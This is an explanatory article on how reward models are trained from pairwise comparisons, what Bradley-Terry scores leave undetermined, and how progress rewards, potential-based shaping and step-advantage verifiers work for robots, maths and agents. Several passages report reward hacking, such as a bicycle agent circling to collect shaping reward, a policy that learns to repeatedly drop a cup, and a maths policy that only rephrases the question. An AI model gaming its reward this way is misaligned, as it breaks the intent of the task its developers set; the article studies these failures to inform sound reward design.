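# Reward Models for Progress and Generative Reward Models: What Pairwise Preference Training Leaves Unsolved

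## What does a reward model learn from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a learned model that scores the behaviour of another AI system, so that training can reinforce whatever scores well. Developers use reward models for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or doing a clean backflip, but that people can recognise when they see them achieved. The system being trained is called the "policy", a rule for choosing the next action or, in a language model, the next word.

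Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt (the request put to the language model) and picks the better one. Developers usually collect many such choices, fit a reward model to predict them, and then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran these steps concurrently for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, spending a few seconds on each choice, while the researchers kept refitting the reward model and training the policy against it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

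OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, applied the same sequence to a general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and each ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a scalar reward model, meaning a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. In the final stage, the policy's reward was that number minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

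Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that people made fewer errors when they compared items directly than when their ratings were converted into comparisons. This held in all seven tasks they ran on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, though the advantage varied widely. The error rates were 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 29% against 31% for product taglines. Comparing was also faster in every task. Ratings from 0 to 100 seem more informative than either-or choices, and any two ratings can be turned into a comparison. But treating ratings as if they contain comparisons assumes that people compare by first rating each item, and these results count against that assumption.

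One problem with ratings is that people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, each expert annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs instead. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports the same pattern for computer-generated gestures, with a reliability coefficient of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

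Comparisons are still noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and people are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of them. For pairs they had first marked "slightly better", the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that comparisons help most once the task is to order the top contenders.

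### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strength. It makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

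Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the loss

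$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the choices people actually made.

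If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 0.73. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, because the difference is still 1.0. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the probability to 0.88.

The size of the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other. If 73 of 100 people prefer the first response, a gap of about 1.0 fits best. If all 100 prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The gap doesn't measure how much better one response is, because people can be unanimous about a trivial difference, such as a typo, and split over an important one.

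An experiment on eyesight shows how little a choice carries about amounts. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle, a task where the experimenters knew the true difference. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Repeating the question does not solve this, because choice frequencies reflect the true difference multiplied by the viewer's sensitivity, and sensitivity varied sixfold among the 25 participants. (Response times did carry some information about the amount: people answered faster when the difference was large.)

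### What the comparisons leave open

Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so developers choose the zero point themselves. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to have zero mean. A score of 0 means "acceptable", and a negative score means "harmful", only if someone has separately anchored the scale to those meanings.

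Training leaves more than one constant undetermined. As Fang and colleagues explain, scores share a common scale only where a chain of comparisons connects the items. Preference datasets usually compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects responses to different prompts, and one could add a different constant $c(x)$ to the scores for each prompt $x$ without changing the loss. If a reward model gives 3.0 to an answer about arithmetic and 1.0 to an answer about tenancy law, no comparison in the dataset bears on which answer is better. The scores still look comparable because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, but the offset between prompts comes from how the network happens to generalise.

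Even among responses to the same prompt, there are few comparisons. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two language models, had more than 1.7 million votes for ranking 130 models. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. Reward modelling still works because the network predicts scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two responses also informs the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing responses to different prompts, which would connect the otherwise separate sets of comparisons.

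They also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this as well as a Bradley-Terry model. This holds for picking the best of several finished responses, but a training method that averages or adds up scores also depends on the gaps between them. Comparisons of whole responses also don't determine what any part of a response is worth, since the same total can be divided among the steps in many ways.

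### When the assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed score, which every annotator perceives with some error, and that the errors have the same spread for every pair. Sun and colleagues show that the model's formula follows if the difference between an annotator's two errors always comes from one logistic distribution. Christiano and colleagues had already doubted that distribution, because it implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between two scores grows, whereas people make mistakes at a steady rate however large the gap. Their model therefore includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

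A reward model that gives each response a single score can only represent transitive preferences. If it predicts that people mostly prefer A to B and B to C, it must also predict that they mostly prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Ten responses have 45 pairwise preference probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model must reproduce with only nine free score differences.

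Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data that violate its assumptions still yields scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences. They measure closeness by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores. More data does not remove the mismatch. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data obeyed the model and 6.6 when they did not.

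They also point out that some set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly if the winning and losing responses are independent of each other, given the prompt. This condition may well fail in a dataset whose good responses are edited versions of its bad ones, and such datasets are easy to make.

When annotators differ, the "closest fit" can be a strange summary of their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if a dataset mixes people or criteria without recording which produced each comparison, and samples pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by the average share of comparisons they win against the alternatives. The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid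 programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit when the chatbot omits the grant and 20% lose ten. Omitting it lowers average benefit by 1.2 units, but the scores still favour omission because it wins four comparisons in five and the data don't record how much each user gains or loses.

The developers generally cannot recover the two groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Fang and colleagues describe a partial exception for a mixture of exactly two types, but it needs comparisons between all pairs among at least five items, far more than most preference datasets have.

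Uneven attention from annotators can make the Bradley-Terry fit rank responses incorrectly, even when all annotators want the same thing. Xing shows that if annotators were equally careless about every pair, the scores would shrink by a common factor and the ranking would not change. But suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the flaws in C are much easier to spot next to B than next to A. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better response in every pair, yet the fit ranks B first because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does. The Borda count also ranks B first, since B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close in quality from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce a near-even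 split, and the model treats both as a small gap in quality. Pairs with hidden differences matter more for safety because they include those where one answer is subtly misleading.

The Bradley-Terry model seems to summarize pooled preferences fairly well. Xing examined 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models and rejected the hypothesis that any set of scores, with one score per model, produced them (p = 0.008). However, the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the p-value rose to 0.06 when ties counted as half a win. These votes rank whole models and average over many prompts, so they are weak evidence about individual responses. The reversals above are a reason to distrust the Bradley-Terry model on particular pairs, especially where annotators are likely to miss something.

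### Group-relative training

How much the missing zero point matters depends on how training uses the scores. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight of response $i$, called its advantage, as $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mu)/(s + \epsilon)$, where $r_i$ is its score, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt has no effect. But if all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and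 the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the responses were all excellent or all useless. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, this happened in 28–45% of training batches. A scalar reward model rarely gives exact ties, but dividing by $s$ can magnify meaningless differences. Two responses scoring 1.01 and 1.00 get almost the same advantages as two scoring 2 and 1. Without the division, as in the analysis in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the size of the update grows with the spread of the scores. With or without it, the method needs scores that differ within a group because the responses differ in quality.

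Pairwise preference training was developed to compare finished responses to one prompt, using a fixed model that outputs a number. Newer reward models depart from this setup in three ways. Some score unfinished work by whether the attempt has moved closer to success. Others generate reasoning before giving a verdict, so the verdict's probability depends on that reasoning as well as on the responses. Finally, some rewards change during training, either because developers revise the reward model or because the reward depends on what the current policy could achieve.

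## What does it mean to reward progress?

Suppose a robot's task is to put a cup on a shelf. It lifts the cup, drops it, then picks it up again and shelves it. A reward for finishing the task would be the same for this attempt as for one without a drop, and it would be zero for an attempt that failed just short of the shelf. Many developers therefore want to reward progress, meaning how far an attempt has advanced towards completing its task. Progress can also fall during an attempt. Here it might be 0 at the start, 0.5 once the cup is in the air, 0.2 after the drop (because the cup landed nearer the shelf than it began) and 1.0 at the end.

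No sensor measures these numbers directly. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe progress as a hidden property of the task that depends on its history, since the same camera image can mean different amounts of progress in different tasks or after different earlier steps. A further difficulty is that researchers use the word for at least five quantities:

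- *Completion on a fixed scale* is the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.2, 1.0.
- *Signed change between two states* is +0.5 for the lift, −0.3 for the drop and +0.8 for the recovery. One has to add up the changes to find out how much of the task is complete, and errors can add up too.
- *Time remaining* is the number of seconds or steps until the cup is on the shelf. A robot that moves at half the speed has twice as long to go from the same position.
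- *Value under a policy* is the reward, or chance of success, to expect if a stated policy carries on from here. A robot that is good at picking up fallen cups might have a 95% chance of success before the drop and 93% after it. For a robot that can't pick up fallen cups, the chance falls to zero.
- *Step advantage* is how much one step raises or lowers that value. The drop has an advantage of −0.02 for the skilled robot and −0.95 for the clumsy one.

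Unlike completion, which is the same whichever robot is acting, value and step advantage depend on the policy that continues the attempt. A reward defined by either of them therefore changes when that policy changes.

### The five families of robot reward models

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods into five families by the question each model's direct output answers. The examples in the table are from that paper.

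| Family | Question | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | SAFE: a running failure score, which raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ProcVLM: a number from 0 to 1, produced after the model lists the remaining actions |
| Relative | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine: a signed "hop" from −1 to 1 between a state before and a state after |
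| Temporal value | Which stage has it reached, and how well is it going? | RynnValue: the seconds left until completion |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Robometer: progress, success and a preference between attempts, from one network |

The families don't match the five quantities one to one. The temporal value family includes time remaining, progress within a stage, and value under a policy. The relative family includes signed changes and scores fitted to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. Liang and colleagues note that such scores are meaningful only for ranking items like those compared in training. A Bradley-Terry score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the task is half done, even if developers rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

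Models within one family can also score the same event differently. For example, a robot may back its gripper away from an object to grasp it better. Liang and colleagues explain that a score based on visual distance to the goal can count this as a setback. A score learned from the timing of demonstrations can reward the retreat whether or not it helps. A model that first writes out a procedure and scores progress against it can reward the retreat if the procedure includes that step.

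The right response to a setback also depends on the quantity being estimated. After the cup falls, a completion score should drop, but a value estimate for the skilled robot should barely change, which doesn't mean the model failed to detect the fall. Liang and colleagues therefore designed their benchmark to test only the sign of a policy-indexed model's response to a fall, not its size.

### Progress and correctness

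Reward models that score individual steps are usually called process reward models. In mathematics, they conventionally scored each step for correctness and relevance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that this is the wrong target if the aim is to reach more correct final answers. A step that restates the question contains no error but does not bring the model closer to a solution. A model may also need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the answer.

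The distinction matters more for agents, which are language models that act over many turns using tools or web pages. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that many of an agent's actions are neither correct nor incorrect. If an agent clicks a poor link, it can press the back button and lose almost nothing. If it has to log in before posting a comment, it must leave the page where the comment belongs, which is a step backwards by any measure of distance from that page. In both cases, the action's effect on the chance of finishing the task is what matters.

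Rewarding progress instead of correctness can reward a wrong step that happens to lead to the right answer. Progress rewards are therefore a poor substitute for checking the reasoning when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

### Potential-based shaping

It isn't obvious how to turn even a perfect measure of progress into a reward. Suppose the developers reward every increase in progress. The attempt with the drop earns 0.5 for the lift and 0.8 for the recovery, 1.3 in total, while an attempt with no drop earns 1.0. Each further drop and recovery adds 0.3, so the best policy under this reward keeps dropping the cup. Rewarding the current level of progress at every step has a similar flaw, since the attempt with the drop earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.7 and the attempt with no drop earns 1.5.

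This has happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. One-off bonuses for reaching a milestone don't accumulate like this, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that they can still change which attempts score best.

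Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The developers choose a function $\Phi$, called the potential, which assigns a number to each state, and they add to the task reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Using progress as the potential and a discount of 0.99, the three steps of the cup example earn:

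- lift: $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0 \approx +0.50$
- drop: $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \approx -0.30$
- recovery and shelving: $0.99 \times 1.0 - 0.2 = +0.79$

The drop now costs about as much as it undid. To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the shaping rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps, discounting each one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) writes out the sum, in which every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

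$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of every final state is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The same holds from any later state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

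*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still contain steps that earn a positive shaping reward. The guarantee is only that going round the loop can't raise the total.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks of finite length every final state must have a potential of zero. The cup example breaks this condition because it ends at 1.0. If the developers set that last potential to zero, the final step earns a shaping reward of −0.2 instead of +0.79, and the shaping adds up to zero over the attempt. With a task reward of 1 for success, the final step still earns +0.8 in total. If they leave the last potential at 1.0, attempts that stop at a higher level of progress earn more, even if they don't complete the task.

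*Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, deliberately drops the requirement so that a failed attempt can earn credit for partial progress. Its potential equals 1 only when the task's automatic check passes, so any attempt that passes still outscores any that fails. Partial credit is particularly useful in group-relative training, where a group of responses with equal scores produces no learning. Under proper potential-based shaping, all attempts from the same starting point have the same discounted shaping total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Such shaping can help only if training uses it step by step, as in *PGPO* (2026), which turns one-step differences in estimated potential into separate advantages for an agent's actions.

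### When the potential is wrong

Now suppose the developers' progress model mostly tracks elapsed time. It outputs 0.6 after the drop instead of 0.2, because most attempts are further along by that point. The drop then earns a small positive reward, $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \approx +0.09$, even though it was a mistake.

The theorem still holds, because the potential can be any function of the state, which here includes the clock. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore still the best policy for the original task. Under extra conditions, this is also true for some potentials that change during training. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy in a reasonable time.

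*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example from a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the attempt. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Halfway there, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because a final state must have a potential of zero and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole attempt, stepping into the lava and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward separates them. A learner that has rarely seen the goal may take a long time to discover the difference.

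*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) analyzes shaping in Q-learning, a method that maintains an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. It shows that shaping with a potential $\Phi$ produces the same updates as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates and learning without shaping. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as good initial estimates. With a bad potential, the learner can take time exponential in the size of the problem to first reach the goal.

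This is awkward for scores learned from pairwise comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary. If developers use those scores as a potential with a discount of 0.99, adding 10 to every score lowers the reward for each ordinary step by 0.1 and for the final step by 10. The best policy doesn't change, but the learner receives very different rewards.

The ideal potential would be $V^*(s)$, the total reward expected from state $s$ under the best policy. Klassen notes that this makes learning easy. The value of an action under the shaped reward is then $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, its step advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. Nobody has $V^*$ at the start of training, so developers have to use the value of some other policy.

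### Step advantages under a prover

Setlur and colleagues brought this idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. They define the reward for a step as

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

where $\mu$ is a separate policy that they call the prover, $V^\mu(s)$ is the chance that the prover reaches the right answer from $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is that chance once the step $a$ has been added. They train a model called a process advantage verifier to predict this quantity, using labels from solutions that the prover completes.

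Rewarding progress means rewarding the change in value, not the value itself, because the value may be high even if the latest step didn't help. In one illustration, a search procedure has two partial solutions to extend. A step from the more promising one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from the weaker one raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value alone keeps the harmful step and discards the partial solution that was improving.

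The prover has to differ from the policy being trained because ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates the policy's own advantages from the final results, so adding them again gives the same update. The policy $\pi$ therefore learns from $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$, which is its own chance of success after the step plus the prover's advantage weighted by $\alpha$.

A prover's advantages are close to zero if it is so weak that it fails from nearly everywhere, or so strong that it succeeds from nearly everywhere, even after a useless step. The paper's "best-of-$K$" provers show this trade-off. Such a prover makes $K$ attempts with the original policy and succeeds if any of them does, which turns a chance of success $p$ into $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the original policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another. With $K=4$, the chances become 34% and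 76%, and the gap between the steps grows from 20 percentage points to 42. With $K=32$, they become 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. Setlur and colleagues found that $K=4$ worked best in their search experiments.

They also derive a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the policy might take, and falls when the steps that score well under the prover differ from those that score well under the policy. The bound doesn't depend directly on the prover's strength, so a prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train. In the search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than a 27-billion-parameter prover did.

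This method is close to potential-based shaping but not identical to it. Text generation has no randomness after a step is chosen, so a step's advantage is the difference in the prover's value before and after it. Over a full solution, these differences add up to the final result minus a constant. If training also credited each step with all the later differences, they would reduce to the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own advantage, so the bonus influences what the policy learns. But this gives up shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same, which is why the prover must not disagree with the policy too much.

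Before this work, automatically labelled process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. With Gemma 2 models on the MATH benchmark, the 2024 paper reported that search was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with outcome rewards, and training needed only a sixth to a fifth as many samples. These models were small by current standards, and the results matter now mainly as the first strong evidence for rewarding step advantages. When the researchers used a strong prover's value as the reward instead of its advantage, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing never reduced the prover's high chance of success, so every repetition earned a high reward.

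### AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues adapted the approach to agents in *AgentPRM*. Their model outputs one number for each action, and they train it for what they call promise and progress. Promise is the expected success after the action, $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, and progress is the change in that number since the previous action. Unlike Setlur and colleagues, they use the agent's own policy $\pi$ and no separate prover. If $M_t$ is the model's output at step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ is the training label, the loss is the average of

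$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 + \beta\,\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

with $\beta$, the weight on progress, set to 1. The second term adds no new information, because a model that predicted every label exactly would also get every difference right. It changes which errors are expensive. If the model is 0.1 too high at two consecutive steps, the errors cancel in the second term. If it is 0.1 too high at one and 0.1 too low at the next, it gets the change wrong by 0.2 and pays for that, which is sensible when the purpose is to say which actions helped.

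The researchers tested the model mostly by using it to choose among an agent's possible actions. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and their largest search, success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, was 76.0%, against 54.5% for a model trained on value alone. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%. On BabyAI, a grid world, they were 89.8 and 89.1, which is hardly a difference on a test of 90 tasks. Removing the progress term lowered performance, so the gain doesn't come only from their more efficient way of making labels. I expect the progress term to help most where success is still far from certain, but three environments are too few to establish that.

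### Reading a step advantage from a trained model

Labelling an agent's steps is expensive, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone to try an alternative. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning may already have produced the step advantages as a by-product. One can calculate them from two versions of the same language model: the trained policy and the reference policy that training started from.

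The derivation assumes that training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as InstructGPT's did. At each state, the best policy then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\tilde Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty, and $\tilde Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$ if the best policy continues, minus the penalties on later steps. Solving this with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one gives

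$$\tilde\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\tilde Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log(\tilde\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tilde Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log Z(s)$. Substituting this into the first expression shows that the value of the state, $\tilde V^*(s)$, equals $\beta\log Z(s)$. The step advantage is the gap between $\tilde Q^*(s,a)$ and $\tilde V^*(s)$, so it comes to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies:

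$$\tilde A^*(s,a) = \beta\,\big[\log\tilde\pi^*(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big]$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raised the probability of a word from 0.2 to 0.4, that word has an advantage of about 0.07. Earlier work used the same ratio of new to old probability to recover the reward itself, but that fails when the environment responds unpredictably, as a customer or a website does. The advantage avoids this problem because $\tilde Q^*$ already averages over the possible responses.

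The result is exact only if the trained policy is optimal for the penalised objective, the reference is the one used in training, and the reference gives every action some probability. The advantage also includes the penalty, so it isn't purely a change in the chance of success. The trained policy's own choices have a positive log-ratio on average, so a positive score doesn't by itself show that a step is better than usual. Many current methods replace the penalty with clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Oh and colleagues prove that a limit on the ratio keeps the two policies close, but closeness alone doesn't make the log-ratio equal to the advantage.

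The experiments used the method to choose among finished attempts, not as a training reward. For each task, an agent made eight attempts and the log-ratio was used to pick one. Average success across four benchmarks rose from 33.1% for a random pick to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. A perfect selector would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%. The gains came mainly from WebShop and an airline customer-service benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests general office tasks, a single attempt with no random sampling did better than the pick from eight.

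These figures are somewhat inflated because, for each benchmark and model, the researchers chose the best of 25 ways to combine word-level scores. With one fixed rule for each use, the method still ranked first of eight at picking attempts. It ranked second at predicting whether an attempt had succeeded, behind a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, and the researchers don't claim that its differences are statistically significant.

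A controlled experiment shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the log-ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat a random pick by only 4.1 percentage points when they replaced it with an earlier version of the model. Most developers don't publish the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began, so outsiders usually have to use a substitute.

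## Why can a model that ranks whole attempts well still misjudge progress?

Labelling individual steps takes extra attempts, a second model or careful annotation. Comparing whole attempts is much easier, because any log that records successes and failures already contains pairs with a known winner. A reward model fitted to those pairs also gives scores for single steps, but these may not reliably measure progress, because many different sets of step scores fit the same pairs equally well.

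### What a total leaves open

Developers who learn step rewards from comparisons usually assume that an attempt's score is the sum of its step rewards. Christiano and colleagues made this assumption for their short clips. For two attempts $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t^1,a_t^1) - \sum_{t} r(s_t^2,a_t^2)\Big)$$

where $r(s_t^1,a_t^1)$ is the reward for step $t$ of $\tau_1$, and likewise for $\tau_2$. The step rewards affect the prediction only through the two totals. Here are two candidate reward models for the attempt in which the robot drops the cup:

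| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Drop | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Recovery and shelving | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If this attempt is compared with one whose rewards total 0.4, both models predict that people will prefer this attempt with probability $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$. Repeating the comparison would not distinguish the models, even though model B rewards the robot for dropping the cup.

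The loss does not favour model A either. When this attempt wins, the derivative of the loss with respect to each of its step rewards is $-(1-0.65) = -0.35$, so training pushes up the rewards for the drop and the lift equally. In practice, a network gives similar scores to similar-looking steps, so drops in losing attempts push the score for drops back down. The learned reward for a drop then depends on how often drops appear in winning and losing attempts, which is not the same as how much harm a drop does.

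The problem is worse if the step rewards are changes in a progress score $p$, because the changes telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)\big] = p(s_T) - p(s_0)$$

For the cup, $(0.5-0)+(0.2-0.5)+(1.0-0.2)=1.0$. Any other values in place of 0.5 and 0.2 would give the same total, and model B uses 0.2 and 0.5. Whole-attempt comparisons therefore constrain the progress score only at the start and the end. Collecting more completed attempts with more drops doesn't help, because every fall and recovery in the score cancels out. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe, but it also means that a bad potential doesn't show up in the totals.

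### What would pin down the middle

Comparing shorter clips helps most directly. If people compare a clip of the lift with a clip of the drop, model A predicts a 0.69 probability that they will prefer the lift, and model B predicts 0.48. A modest number of answers would be enough to distinguish the models.

Comparing attempts that share states can also isolate the effect of a single step. Suppose two attempts include the same lift, but one stops with the cup still in the air and the other stops just after the drop. The difference between their totals is the effect of the drop. But someone has to judge which unfinished attempt got further. A log that records only success and failure would list both as failures, so it can't be used to compare them.

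The attempts also have to vary enough to separate the effects of different events. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses Bradley-Terry models in which an attempt's score is a weighted sum of features added up over its steps. How well the comparisons determine the weights depends on the covariance of the feature differences between attempts. If every recorded drop is followed by a successful pick-up, the features "dropped" and "picked up again" always rise together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of −0.3 for "dropped" and +0.3 for "picked up again" then fit as well as +0.3 and −0.3. Regularisation, a penalty that favours small weights, gives a single answer but introduces a bias that the error bound has to include.

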